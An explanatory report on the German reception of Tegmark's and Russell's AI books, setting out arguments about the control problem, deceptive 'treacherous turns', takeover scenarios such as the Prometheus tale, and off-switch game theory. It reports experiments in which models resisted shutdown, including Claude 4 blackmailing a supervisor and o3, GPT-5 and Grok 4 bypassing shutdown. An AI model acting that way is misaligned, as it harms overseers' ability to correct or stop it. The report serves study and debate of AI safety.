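# The German Reception of Max Tegmark's "Leben 3.0" and Stuart Russell's "Human Compatible", 2017 to 2020

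## What were the two books, and what debate did they enter?

"Leben 3.0" and "Human Compatible" are the German editions of two popular books about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). The physicist Max Tegmark wrote the first, which Ullstein published in 2017. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote the second, which mitp published in 2020. Both authors warn that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves, and that humanity might not survive this. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had given German readers much the same warning in 2014, in "Superintelligenz".

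Three terms recur in the discussion of these books. A superintelligence is a machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The control problem is how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. In the preface to *Superintelligenz*, Bostrom (2014) calls it the "Kontrollproblem" and suspects that humanity will get only one attempt at solving it, because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences. An existential risk ("existentielles Risiko") is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An essay in Bostrom's collection *Die Zukunft der Menschheit* argues for making the avoidance of such risks a global priority.

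### The authors and their arguments

Tegmark, born in Stockholm in 1967, earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1994 with a thesis on the early universe. He became a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was known for his work in cosmology before he turned to AI. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from advanced technology.

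Tegmark's book appeared in English as "Life 3.0" on 29 August 2017, according to the *Media Center* of its American publisher, Knopf Doubleday (2017). Tegmark sorts life into three stages. In the first, evolution shapes both the bodies and the behaviour of the simplest organisms. In the second, humans can redesign their behaviour through learning and culture. In the third, life could also redesign its own hardware. He argues that the danger from machines of this third kind lies in goals that differ from human ones, not in malice. He also describes a dozen possible futures, from utopias to extinction, so that readers can decide which they would want.

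Russell, an Englishman from Birmingham, was already a professor at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. In the opening chapter of the German edition of *Human Compatible* (mitp, 2020), he recalls trying at thirteen to make a pocket calculator intelligent, although its programs could hold only 36 characters. He and Peter Norvig wrote an AI textbook, first published in 1995. They asked in its last section what would happen if the field succeeded, but gave no firm answer. By the third edition, in 2010, many people had concluded that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, though Russell notes that most were from outside the field. By 2013 he was himself convinced that the issue was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

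Russell's *Human Compatible* came out in English on 8 October 2019, as CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley, announced in *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019). Russell argues that AI research rests on a mistake: engineers build machines to pursue fixed goals, but nobody can be sure of specifying the right ones. A very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. He proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want, and therefore ask permission and allow people to switch them off.

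In a talk at a London art gallery in November 2013, Russell said that success in building superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. The following April, the physicists Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Stephen Hawking used the line about the biggest event in an article for the Huffington Post. Russell says he has been publicly known since that article as the researcher who thinks his own field may endanger humanity.

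They also supported each other's books. Russell reviewed "Life 3.0" for the journal Nature and said he was unlikely to disagree strongly with its premise. Tegmark read drafts of "Human Compatible", and CHAI printed his praise of it. Penguin's page for *Life 3.0* (2017) includes a recommendation from Bostrom. The three men largely share the same warning, and differ most clearly in their training and in how they present the danger. Bostrom presents it as a question of philosophy, Tegmark as one of physics and the future of life, and Russell as one of engineering.

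### How German-language media review non-fiction

Most reviews of serious non-fiction in German newspapers appear in the Feuilleton, the arts and ideas section. It publishes criticism of theatre, music and film, and essays on politics, science and philosophy. Reviewers have room to dispute a book's thesis at length. They are often critics with a background in the humanities, so a book about intelligent machines may be reviewed by someone who knows a good deal about theories of mind and much less about programming.

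Public radio is the second main channel. Deutschlandfunk and its sister station Deutschlandfunk Kultur have regular book programmes, including "Andruck" for political non-fiction and "Lesart" for books in general. A critic may give a short assessment of a book or discuss it with the presenter, and sometimes the author is interviewed. An author interview is publicity more than judgement, so it is weaker evidence than a review of how critics received a book.

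The website Perlentaucher summarises reviews from the main newspapers and broadcasters and groups them by book. It is the usual starting point for tracing a book's German reception. Its editors write short summaries in their own words, which can make a verdict seem harsher or milder than it was in the original review. The site also covers a limited set of outlets, so a book with no entry may still have been reviewed in a regional paper or a trade magazine.

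The specialist press includes the popular science magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft and the computer magazine c't. Their reviewers are more likely to have technical training, and their readers may want to know whether a proposal would work. Russell's book, with its appendices on search, logic and probability, is an obvious candidate for review there.

### The German debate on AI, 2014 to 2020

Suhrkamp published Bostrom's "Superintelligenz" in Jan-Erik Strasser's translation in 2014. The research centre CAIS describes AI as a niche topic in news coverage until the mid-2010s. Suhrkamp issued a special edition of the book in 2016, which reached its fourth printing in 2020, so German readers could still buy it new when Tegmark's and Russell's books arrived.

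In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and in 2017 it beat the reigning champion, Ke Jie. Russell writes in the mitp edition that experts had not expected this before 2097, if ever. Later authors could therefore cite a famous case of a machine succeeding much earlier than experts had expected, which Bostrom could not do in 2014.

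German coverage of AI and algorithms grew sharply over these years. The fullest study of it is Fischer and Puschmann's *Wie Deutschland über Algorithmen schreibt* (2021), written for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation. They gathered about 18,000 articles published between January 2005 and June 2020, some 13,000 from national newspapers and magazines and the rest from specialist websites. In *Blinde Flecken beim Gemeinwohl*, a policy paper based on that study, Hustedt and Overdiek report that the monthly count rose from 17 articles in 2010 to 498 in 2020, with faster growth from 2017. "Leben 3.0" appeared that year, and AlphaGo had its first victory the year before, but the timing alone does not show that either contributed to the growth. Hustedt and Overdiek link the attention to the spread of the technology in business and society.

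In November 2018 three federal ministries (research, economic affairs and labour) published a joint national AI strategy. Köstler and Ossewaarde (2021), in *The making of AI society*, compared it and related government papers with 47 newspaper articles from Die Welt, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), Die Zeit and the taz. In their reading, the government presented AI as the key to Germany's prosperity and as a race in which the country had fallen behind the United States and China, and it saw doing too little as the greatest danger. The strategy mentioned discrimination and surveillance, but Köstler and Ossewaarde find that it presented them mostly as problems in countries without Germany's legal protections.

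Russell worries about what happens if AI research succeeds, whereas the German government feared that Germany would not succeed at it.

The newspapers largely accepted the economic part of this story. Die Welt wrote that "doubters must not control the debate about new technologies". The papers were more critical of the politics, and they directed their scepticism at ministries and companies. They called the strategy vague, and some articles treated "ethical AI" as a marketing phrase that left the power of industry untouched.

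A parliamentary commission on AI sat from 2018 to 2020. According to Hoffmann's *Nicht besonders clever*, its final report concluded that the development of AI was not bad in itself but needed democratic shaping. The German edition of Yuval Noah Harari's "Homo Deus", a bestseller about humanity's technological future, is often dated to 2017. The "Wissenschaftsjahr" on AI, a year of public science events organised by the research ministry, is often dated to 2019. No primary record of either was found.

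### Which worries dominated

Fischer and Puschmann ran a computer analysis of the whole collection and had three people code a random sample of 300 articles by hand. Of the coded articles, 42 per cent focused on opportunities and 12 per cent on risks. New products and applications were by far the most common occasion for writing about AI. The views of business people appeared in 37 per cent of the articles, those of politicians in 7 per cent and those of civil society representatives in 4 per cent.

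| Worry | Place in the coverage that Fischer and Puschmann coded |
|---|---|
| People understand too little about AI | Among the most frequent |
| Too little oversight of AI in use | Among the most frequent |
| Opaque systems, data protection | Frequent |
| Machines replacing people, job losses | Rare |
| Weapons | No category |
| Superintelligence | No category |

Surveillance has no exact match among the study's eleven risk categories; the nearest, excessive control by the state or by companies, is broader. Work was a fairly common subject, but the threat of mass replacement of workers seldom appeared. The subject was common enough for Gür-Seker (2021) to devote a separate study, *Künstliche Intelligenz und die Zukunft der Arbeit*, to the online debate about work.

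The missing category for superintelligence is weak evidence that few articles covered the subject, because Fischer and Puschmann fixed their categories in advance and their list of risks had no place for an article about machines taking over. Their computer analysis is better evidence, because the program formed its topics from the words in the texts. None of the 18 topics they kept is about superintelligence; they include Google and Facebook, finance, IT security, health and criminal prosecution. But Fischer and Puschmann had discarded other topics as off the subject, and a theme confined to a few dozen book reviews and interviews would hardly show up among 18,000 texts.

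Köstler and Ossewaarde's sample is limited in a similar way. None of the six ways of presenting AI that they identify concerns superintelligence, but they searched for articles on the government's strategy and for "artificial intelligence" combined with "competition", "participation" or "innovation". They also left out interviews, one of the main ways a foreign author reaches German newspaper readers.

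Together, the two studies make it likely that superintelligence was a marginal subject in everyday reporting, but they offer little evidence about the Feuilleton. Fischer and Puschmann report that coverage in the FAZ, the Süddeutsche Zeitung and Die Zeit, all papers with substantial Feuilletons, seemed more balanced in tone than in Bild or the business daily Handelsblatt, though they warn that the numbers are small.

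The word "Kontrolle" was also ambiguous. When German journalists wrote about a lack of "Kontrolle", they usually meant that public authorities were not supervising the companies and agencies that use algorithms. Bostrom and Russell mean that people might be unable to stop the machine. A reader used to the first meaning could take "Kontrollproblem" for a call for regulation and agree with it without accepting their thesis.

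### The question

The author's discipline may have changed how the warning was received. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in his advance praise for "Human Compatible", set Russell apart from "outside alarmists and futurists", and Fischer and Puschmann suspect that journalists quote scientists in articles about new products partly to make the claims more credible. An AI professor who warns about AI is hard to dismiss as ignorant of the subject. A physicist has the standing of a natural scientist but is an outsider to the field. A philosopher has neither advantage, although readers of the Feuilleton may be the best prepared for his kind of argument.

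This report counts objections to the claim that advanced AI could be catastrophic as resistance, but not complaints that a book is too long or badly written. The comparison is imperfect because the three books entered different debates. Bostrom's came out before AlphaGo, when few German journalists wrote about AI. Tegmark's appeared as coverage was accelerating, and Russell's after the government had made AI a national project. If reviewers were gentler with the later books, the authors' professions could explain it, but so could the passage of six years.

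## How does each author argue that advanced AI is dangerous?

Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell agree that a machine could destroy humanity without malice. It would only need great ability, a goal that conflicts with human survival, and a way to keep people from stopping it. They support this claim with different premises, so a reviewer could reject one author's argument and still accept another's. Bostrom relies mainly on claims about how rational agents behave, Tegmark on claims about physics and the pace of progress, and Russell on a claim about how engineers design machines today.

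### Bostrom: almost any goal can be dangerous

Bostrom builds on two theses from his earlier article *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might therefore have no final goal except making paperclips, and greater intelligence would only make it better at producing them. Bostrom uses the thesis to argue against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself that it ought to treat people well.

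His other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. In "Superintelligenz" he lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A paperclip machine can't make paperclips if it is switched off, and it needs metal, energy and land that people are already using. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and to compete with humanity for resources, although nobody programmed it to do either.

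People might still notice the problem and correct it, so Bostrom adds an argument about speed. He describes the growth of a machine's intelligence as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the machine can do much of the work, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Unless recalcitrance rises as quickly, progress accelerates. Bostrom considers takeoffs lasting decades, months or hours. In a fast takeoff, the leading project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world, before any rival caught up.

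Testing the machine beforehand might not reveal the danger. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines an AI that discovers it could please its sponsor by turning him into a "grinning idiot". The AI will do this if it best fulfils its goal, even though the sponsor would not have wanted it. An AI that is already powerful enough can act at once. A weaker one might hide the idea until nobody can resist, and Bostrom calls the moment it acts the "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in the laboratory would therefore be poor evidence of safety, and the first clear sign of failure could come too late. This is why he suspects humanity will get only one attempt at the control problem.

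The philosopher Gregor Betz reconstructed Bostrom's argument for a university seminar in Karlsruhe. According to Betz's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, and that such an explosion is a serious possibility. One premise is that an early superintelligence would have the means to bring any resource on Earth, including people, under its control. Bostrom does not claim that catastrophe is certain, so a reviewer who accuses him of prophesying doom misstates his conclusion. But the premises all concern machines that nobody had built in 2014, so a reviewer had to judge them by reasoning alone.

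Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds two gaps in the step from instrumental convergence to machines that resist shutdown. First, self-preservation may help with one goal, but a machine may have many, possibly including respect for human wishes, and nobody can predict its behaviour without knowing what those goals are and how much each one counts. Second, human extinction would itself ruin many goals. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the machine cares little about human welfare or cares more about something else.

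Bostrom replies that human values are complicated and hard to put into code, so a machine is unlikely to acquire them by default. This argument was more persuasive in 2014 than it is when applied to systems trained on enormous amounts of human writing. Those systems contain a great deal of information about what people value, though they may not act on it.

Reviewers in 2014 had no experiments on this question to consult. Thorstad discusses two later ones. In the first, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In the second, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three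 most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown and kept working in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad regards this as weak evidence for a catastrophe. The task was harmless, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated it in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Still, the results count against an objection from the 2010s that an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless someone had explicitly programmed it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports this objection. Schlatter's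 models may have resisted simply because they were trying to finish the task, which is the mechanism Bostrom describes.

### Tegmark: life that redesigns itself

Tegmark begins with the history of life. In *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, a review for Physics Today, the physicist Brian Keating (2018) explains that Tegmark counts as alive anything that processes information and preserves its complexity when it replicates. An organism's body is its hardware, and its skills and knowledge are its software. Tegmark calls bacteria Life 1.0 and humans, who can change only their software, Life 2.0. Machines that redesign themselves would be Life 3.0. The boundaries are not sharp. People with artificial limbs have already improved their hardware a little, so Keating places humanity at "Life 2.1" at best.

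Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and argues that this ability does not depend on any particular material. He compares computation to a wave. Physicists can describe how a wave travels without knowing whether it moves through water or air, and a programmer can describe a calculation without knowing what the computer is made of. If intelligence is a kind of computation, then it does not require a brain, and the laws of physics allow machines far more intelligent than people.

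A reviewer who believes that real thinking requires a living body or conscious experience may object here. Tegmark can largely avoid that dispute because his warning concerns what machines do. He remarks that someone chased by a heat-seeking missile would take no comfort from the thought that machines cannot have goals. Even a reader who doubts that a computer will ever understand anything could accept that it might pursue a target very effectively.

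Tegmark then argues that progress could reach a tipping point when machines become able to design AI themselves and take over the work of improving it from humans. This is close to Bostrom's argument about takeoff, but Tegmark introduces it with a story.

Tegmark's book opens with a 19-page story, which the economist Robin Hanson retells in his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*. A small group, the Omega Team, secretly builds a system called Prometheus that specialises only in programming AI systems. It starts out worse than humans at this, but within five hours it has redesigned its own software four times and surpassed them. After another five hours it can do about half the tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, well enough to earn money. By the third day it can read and write like a person and make world-class animated films, which bring in more money. Over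 the following months, with no competitor coming close, the team gains control of news media, education and public opinion, and finally of the world.

The Omega Team stays in control of Prometheus throughout, and the takeover would have gone faster if the team had been less careful, so the tale doesn't illustrate the control problem. Tegmark uses it to make a takeover seem possible without robot armies, through only money, persuasion and a head start. The tale also makes the reader consider who would own such a machine, which is a more political question than whether it would obey. A reviewer could take the question of ownership seriously while finding extinction far-fetched.

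Tegmark later turns to the control problem, asking whether a machine would keep its original goals as it became more intelligent. People often outgrow their childhood goals, and he sees hints that greater intelligence makes such changes more likely. He writes that nobody yet knows how to build a self-improving AI that is certain to stay friendly, "or even whether it's possible". Even if engineers could do it, people would still have to agree whose goals the machine should have. He therefore thinks old ethical questions, including what gives life meaning, have become urgent.

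Tegmark also argues for acting before anything goes wrong. People have usually made technology safe by learning from accidents, as when they invented the fire extinguisher and the fire brigade after repeated fires. That approach fails once a single accident could outweigh all the technology's benefits. Society already spends more on safety for nuclear reactors than for mousetraps, and Tegmark wants it to treat advanced AI like a reactor. Hanson is unconvinced by the comparison because he thinks excessive precaution has more or less killed nuclear power.

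Tegmark describes a dozen possible futures without predicting which will happen, and several involve no disaster. In one, humans and machines live together peacefully because property rights protect everyone. In another, a benevolent AI runs society under strict rules, and in a third, people confine a superintelligence as an "enslaved god" that produces wealth and technology for them. In darker futures, AI "conquerors" get rid of humanity or an AI "zookeeper" keeps a few people alive much as humans keep animals. In three others, nobody builds a superintelligence because a surveillance state prevents it, society gives up advanced technology, or humanity destroys itself first.

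Some futures are hard to call good or bad. In the "descendants" future, machines replace humans gently, and people regard them as worthy children. Tegmark doubts that this differs much from conquest, because the machines might only be pretending to share human values, and nobody could check once people were gone. Hanson answers that no generation has ever had a guarantee that its children would share its values.

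Hanson's main objection is to the book's central claim. He points out that Tegmark defines Life 3.0 by its ability to redesign hardware but says little about hardware afterwards. Hanson reads the core of the book as a sudden takeoff, which he and others call "foom", in which a system rewrites its own software. He argues that this would require a simple, general design for intelligence that one small team could find and keep secret. The design would also have to make a machine better at everything without much data or hardware for each task.

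Hanson finds little support for this in the book. Tegmark suspects that simpler designs than the human brain exist, notes that human societies have coordinated over ever larger distances, and thinks a world with several superintelligences would probably be unstable. Hanson replies that technology has mostly advanced gradually and that leading teams have usually had only modest leads. Even after acquiring language and reason, humans needed roughly a million years to take over the planet. People also don't learn the way the theory requires. Tegmark's machine first becomes generally intelligent and then masters any task, whereas students mostly learn particular skills and are notoriously bad at applying them elsewhere.

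This is a serious objection to the Omega tale, and it shows that the argument depends little on the three-stage scheme. A reviewer could accept either the scheme or the warning without the other. The objection is less damaging to the book as a whole, because Tegmark acknowledges that a takeoff in days is controversial and spends the rest of that chapter on slower takeoffs and worlds with several powerful AIs. A machine with the wrong goals could still be dangerous if it took twenty years to develop, although people would have more chances to correct it.

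### Russell: a mistake in the design

Russell's argument concerns how engineers already design machines. In the mitp edition, he gives the field's usual definition, that machines are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people give them objectives and switch them on. He calls this the "Standardmodell" and finds it far beyond AI. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists design rules to maximise individual utility or company profit.

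Russell argues that an advanced machine is dangerous if it is given the wrong objective. He quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had just seen a draughts program learn to beat the man who wrote it. Wiener wrote in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Russell calls this difficulty the King Midas problem, after the legend in which Midas is granted his wish that everything he touches turn to gold, and starves because his food turns to gold too. Russell observes that in fairy tales with three wishes, people use the third to undo the first two. A machine more capable than its makers might not let them undo their mistake.

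Russell's present-day example is the software that selects social media posts, which companies typically set to maximise clicks. The algorithm can show people what they like, but it can get more clicks by changing them so that their clicks become easier to predict. Since people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, the algorithm may push users towards extremes. Russell also blames such software for the resurgence of fascism and possibly for the end of the European Union and NATO. These claims go well beyond the mechanism he describes, since many other things affect politics. But the example shows how a simple program could do harm by succeeding at the wrong task, and readers could compare it with their own experience.

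Russell's argument does not depend on a sudden takeoff. He says that superintelligence is not inevitable and will almost certainly not arrive within a few years. He argues only that it would be rash to rule out superintelligence, and supports this with an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said that anyone who expected to get energy from transforming atoms was talking nonsense. Leó Szilárd read this in The Times the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell compares colleagues who deny that AI will ever succeed to a bus driver who speeds towards a cliff and assures the passengers that the petrol will run out first.

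Russell devotes a whole chapter of *Human Compatible* to objections. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (2020), a review by Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI at Cambridge, says he starts with an easy one, that calculators and horses have not taken over the world. He then moves on to harder ones, such as the view that AI will have no destructive traits unless someone builds them in. Russell has therefore already answered many of the usual arguments a reviewer might use to dismiss the danger.

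Russell's remedy is to change the definition. Machines should be beneficial, which means that their actions should achieve human objectives and not their own. He turns this into three principles, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, summarise as follows:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
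2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The first principle gives the machine no separate interest in its own survival. The second prevents it from assuming it already knows what is best. The third gives it a reason to watch people and learn from their choices, including a decision to switch it off.

### The off-switch calculation

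In chapter 8, Russell illustrates the principles with a small calculation, which the index of the German edition lists as the "Ausschalter-Spiel". Neth (2025) retells it in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. A robot is considering whether to book its owner an expensive hotel, but it does not know how much she would like this. As far as it can tell, the value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between -40 and +60. It can book at once, switch itself off, or propose the booking and let her decide.

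| The robot's choice | What happens | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | The value may be anything from -40 to +60 | +10 |
| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |
| Let the owner decide | She allows it in the 60 per cent of cases where it is good for her (average +30) and stops it in the rest | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = +18 |

Letting the owner decide is better than booking by 8 points. The whole gain comes from preventing the bad cases, which have a probability of 40 per cent and an average value of -20 (0.4 × 20 = 8). The robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone because the owner will use it only when the robot would otherwise do harm.

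A robot that was certain of the value would have no such reason to ask. If it knew the hotel was worth exactly +10, asking could never bring more than 10 and would bring less if the owner made a mistake. Russell's machine accepts correction because it is uncertain, so it doesn't need a separate rule about obedience.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Russell among them, had proved the general result three years before the English edition of the book appeared. Let U be the action's unknown value to the human. If the human is rational, the advantage of deferring to her over the robot's best alternative is the smaller of two amounts:

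- the probability that U is positive, multiplied by its average size when it is positive
- the probability that U is negative, multiplied by its average size (ignoring the minus sign) when it is negative

In the hotel example these amounts are 18 and 8, so the gain is the smaller one, 8. Neither amount can be negative, so deferring never makes the robot's expected result worse. If the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible, deferring is strictly better than anything else it can do.

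The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The robot wants exactly what is good for the human.
- The human knows whether the action is good for her and always chooses accordingly.
- Asking her costs nothing.
- Her decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants.
- The robot maximises expected value and updates its beliefs correctly.
- The game consists of a single decision.

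Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss several limits of their own work. They imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because the car has good information about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. In general, a robot has less reason to defer when it is more confident and the human is less reliable. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. They also admit that a robot with another way to learn about human wishes might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

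### What later critics found

Early criticism focused on the assumption that the human is rational. *The Off-Switch Game* treated human mistakes as random noise. Wängberg and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), rebuilt the model so that the human could be rational or irrational. Benavoli and colleagues later objected that the irrational person in this version chooses what is worst for her, which is not how people usually make mistakes. Other researchers questioned whether the human and the robot would have identical interests, and whether the robot could ask the human without any downside.

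A more fundamental weakness of the original off-switch game is that it assumes the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that even a machine serving a perfectly rational human may do better by sometimes avoiding shutdown.

Their example involves deleting files. A user's computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. These are the results of running the code:

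| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user cannot tell which code it has. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of (-1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. Both do better on average if the assistant runs old code without asking her and asks only about new code, which gives (3 - 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4.

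Garber and colleagues also proved that if the human has all the machine's information, the machine can always defer without loss, and that if the machine has all the human's information, it never needs to defer. The second result is a problem for Russell's remedy, because a superintelligence would probably have nearly all the human's information in many situations. Giving the human more information, or the machine less, is not a reliable fix, because it can make the machine defer less often.

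Neth challenges the assumption that the machine will interpret human wishes correctly. He changes the hotel example so that the value lies between -10 and +90, which makes the robot 90 per cent sure that the owner wants the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking is still slightly better. But her answer could sometimes be misleading because the robot mishears her, she is lying, or she does not know what she wants. If the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2 per cent, the robot does better by booking without asking.

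The threshold depends heavily on how confident the robot is. With Russell's original numbers, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 31 per cent, so that robot would keep asking even if it expected almost that share of the answers to be wrong. Neth's objection shows that uncertain machines' willingness to be switched off depends on their starting beliefs, not that they would usually ignore people. Russell introduced uncertainty so that nobody would have to get the goals right in advance, but engineers may find the right starting beliefs just as hard to specify.

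Neth also questions whether the machine would treat the human's decision as useful information, as the proof assumes. Some agents have reason to avoid information, for instance if they give extra weight to the worst case and fear misleading evidence. Updating beliefs perfectly is also generally too demanding for real computers. Neth concludes that theorists must choose between strong assumptions, which yield impressive proofs about machines that may never exist, and weak ones, which cover more machines but prove little.

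Benavoli and colleagues model the human more realistically and reach a more favourable result. She sends the robot information about her preferences, for example by comparing risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and she may be unable to tell two similar recipes apart. They confirm that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. They also find that she gains nothing by lying to it. This answers part of Neth's worry, but only where human and robot have the same interests, and it does not help with honest mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends this approach by adding an explicit shutdown command to the game. The robot can obey the command, block it or cause its own shutdown.

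Other work considers machines that do not follow Russell's principles. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley proves that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their off switch being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. The more patient they are, the more they will give up. Thorstad replies that such an agent may behave differently once someone has asked it to stop, just as his dog likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to. He adds that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that something terrible may happen otherwise, so a machine that cares about human wishes should take it seriously. This is essentially Russell's idea, and Thorstad treats it as a standard solution.

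The critics have therefore not refuted Russell's central insight that uncertainty about what people want can give a machine a reason to accept correction, but they have undermined the guarantee. Russell called his chapter "Nachweislich vorteilhafte KI" ("Provably beneficial AI"), but the proof covers only a human who knows enough, makes no mistakes and can be consulted without any drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already examined human error by 2016, so a technically trained reviewer could have raised it in 2020. The result about private information appeared only in 2024.

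### Evidence, present-day harms and remedies

The authors offer different kinds of evidence. Bostrom gives definitions, distinctions and chains of inference, and his examples are mostly thought experiments. Tegmark combines general claims about physics with a story and a set of scenarios. The story and scenarios make the possibilities vivid, but they cannot show how likely any of them is. Russell also relies on thought experiments for his most serious claims, but he starts from methods that engineers already use and products that his readers know. A sceptical reviewer in 2020 could therefore check at least the beginning of his argument.

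The books also give different amounts of space to present-day harms. Bostrom's is almost entirely about machines that did not yet exist. Tegmark discusses unemployment, suggests a basic income, and describes an open letter against autonomous weapons that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed. Keating nevertheless complains that Tegmark offers no solutions for the AI that already bothers people, such as chatbots. In the mitp edition of Russell's book, the chapter on the misuse of AI takes up 30 of the 264 pages before the appendices. It covers deepfakes, autonomous weapons, job losses and biased algorithms, most of which were familiar in the German debate.

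Dihal finds Russell more practical than Bostrom or Tegmark and commends his treatment of current ethical problems, but she thinks too many people write about superintelligence when algorithmic injustice is more pressing. In her view, global warming or a world war is a far greater danger to the next generation than superintelligence. This objection concerns priorities, and a reviewer who raises it has not necessarily rejected the argument that advanced AI is dangerous.

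The three authors differ most in their remedies. Bostrom examines many possible safeguards, such as confining a machine, limiting its abilities or giving it suitable goals, and finds difficulties with all of them. Tegmark calls for safety research and a broad public discussion about which future people want. Only Russell proposes a particular way of redesigning AI, which he explains and defends in his last four chapters, about a third of the main text. He gives readers more hope than the other two do, but also gives experts more to dispute. If his remedy fails, there is more reason to worry about the danger, so a flaw in the off-switch proof would not refute his warning.

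## Who published the German editions, and how well did they sell?

Ullstein, which published "Leben 3.0", is a general trade publisher of fiction and non-fiction. In *Herbst-Hoffnungen* (2023), the trade magazine buchreport's survey of booksellers' favourites of the season, an Ullstein novel by the crime writer Nele Neuhaus was among the titles named most often. mitp, which published "Human Compatible", is a computing publisher in Frechen, near Cologne. Neither house has much in common with Suhrkamp, Bostrom's German publisher, which is known for literature and theory.

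| | "Leben 3.0" | "Human Compatible" |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Ullstein | mitp |
| Published | 2017, probably November | 2020, June or July |
| Translator | Hubert Mania | Unconfirmed |
| Pages | 528 | 376 |
| Print ISBN | 978-3-550-08145-3 | 978-3-7475-0173-3 |
| Format | Print (binding unconfirmed) and e-book | Paperback and e-book |
| Price | Unconfirmed for 2017 | 15 euros |
| German audiobook | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

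### The editions

The translator and page count of Tegmark's *Leben 3.0* come from the library catalogue of the Technisches Museum in Vienna, which also lists an e-book. The librarians' note that the entry covers later unchanged reprints is a standard cataloguing formula and doesn't show that Ullstein reprinted the book. The publication date usually given, November 2017, is plausible, but searches found no Ullstein page to confirm it. They also found no record of a later German paperback.

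There may still have been a German paperback. The bookshop chain Osiander offers a German edition at 16.99 euros on its page for the English Penguin paperback. The page is undated and doesn't give the German edition's format, so the price could be for a paperback or the e-book.

Tegmark's earlier book on cosmology had already appeared in German as "Unser mathematisches Universum". Apple's bookshop lists it beside "Leben 3.0" on the page for Penguin's English e-book. Ullstein is often named as the publisher of this earlier book too, but this is unconfirmed. If it is correct, Ullstein had already published Tegmark before "Leben 3.0".

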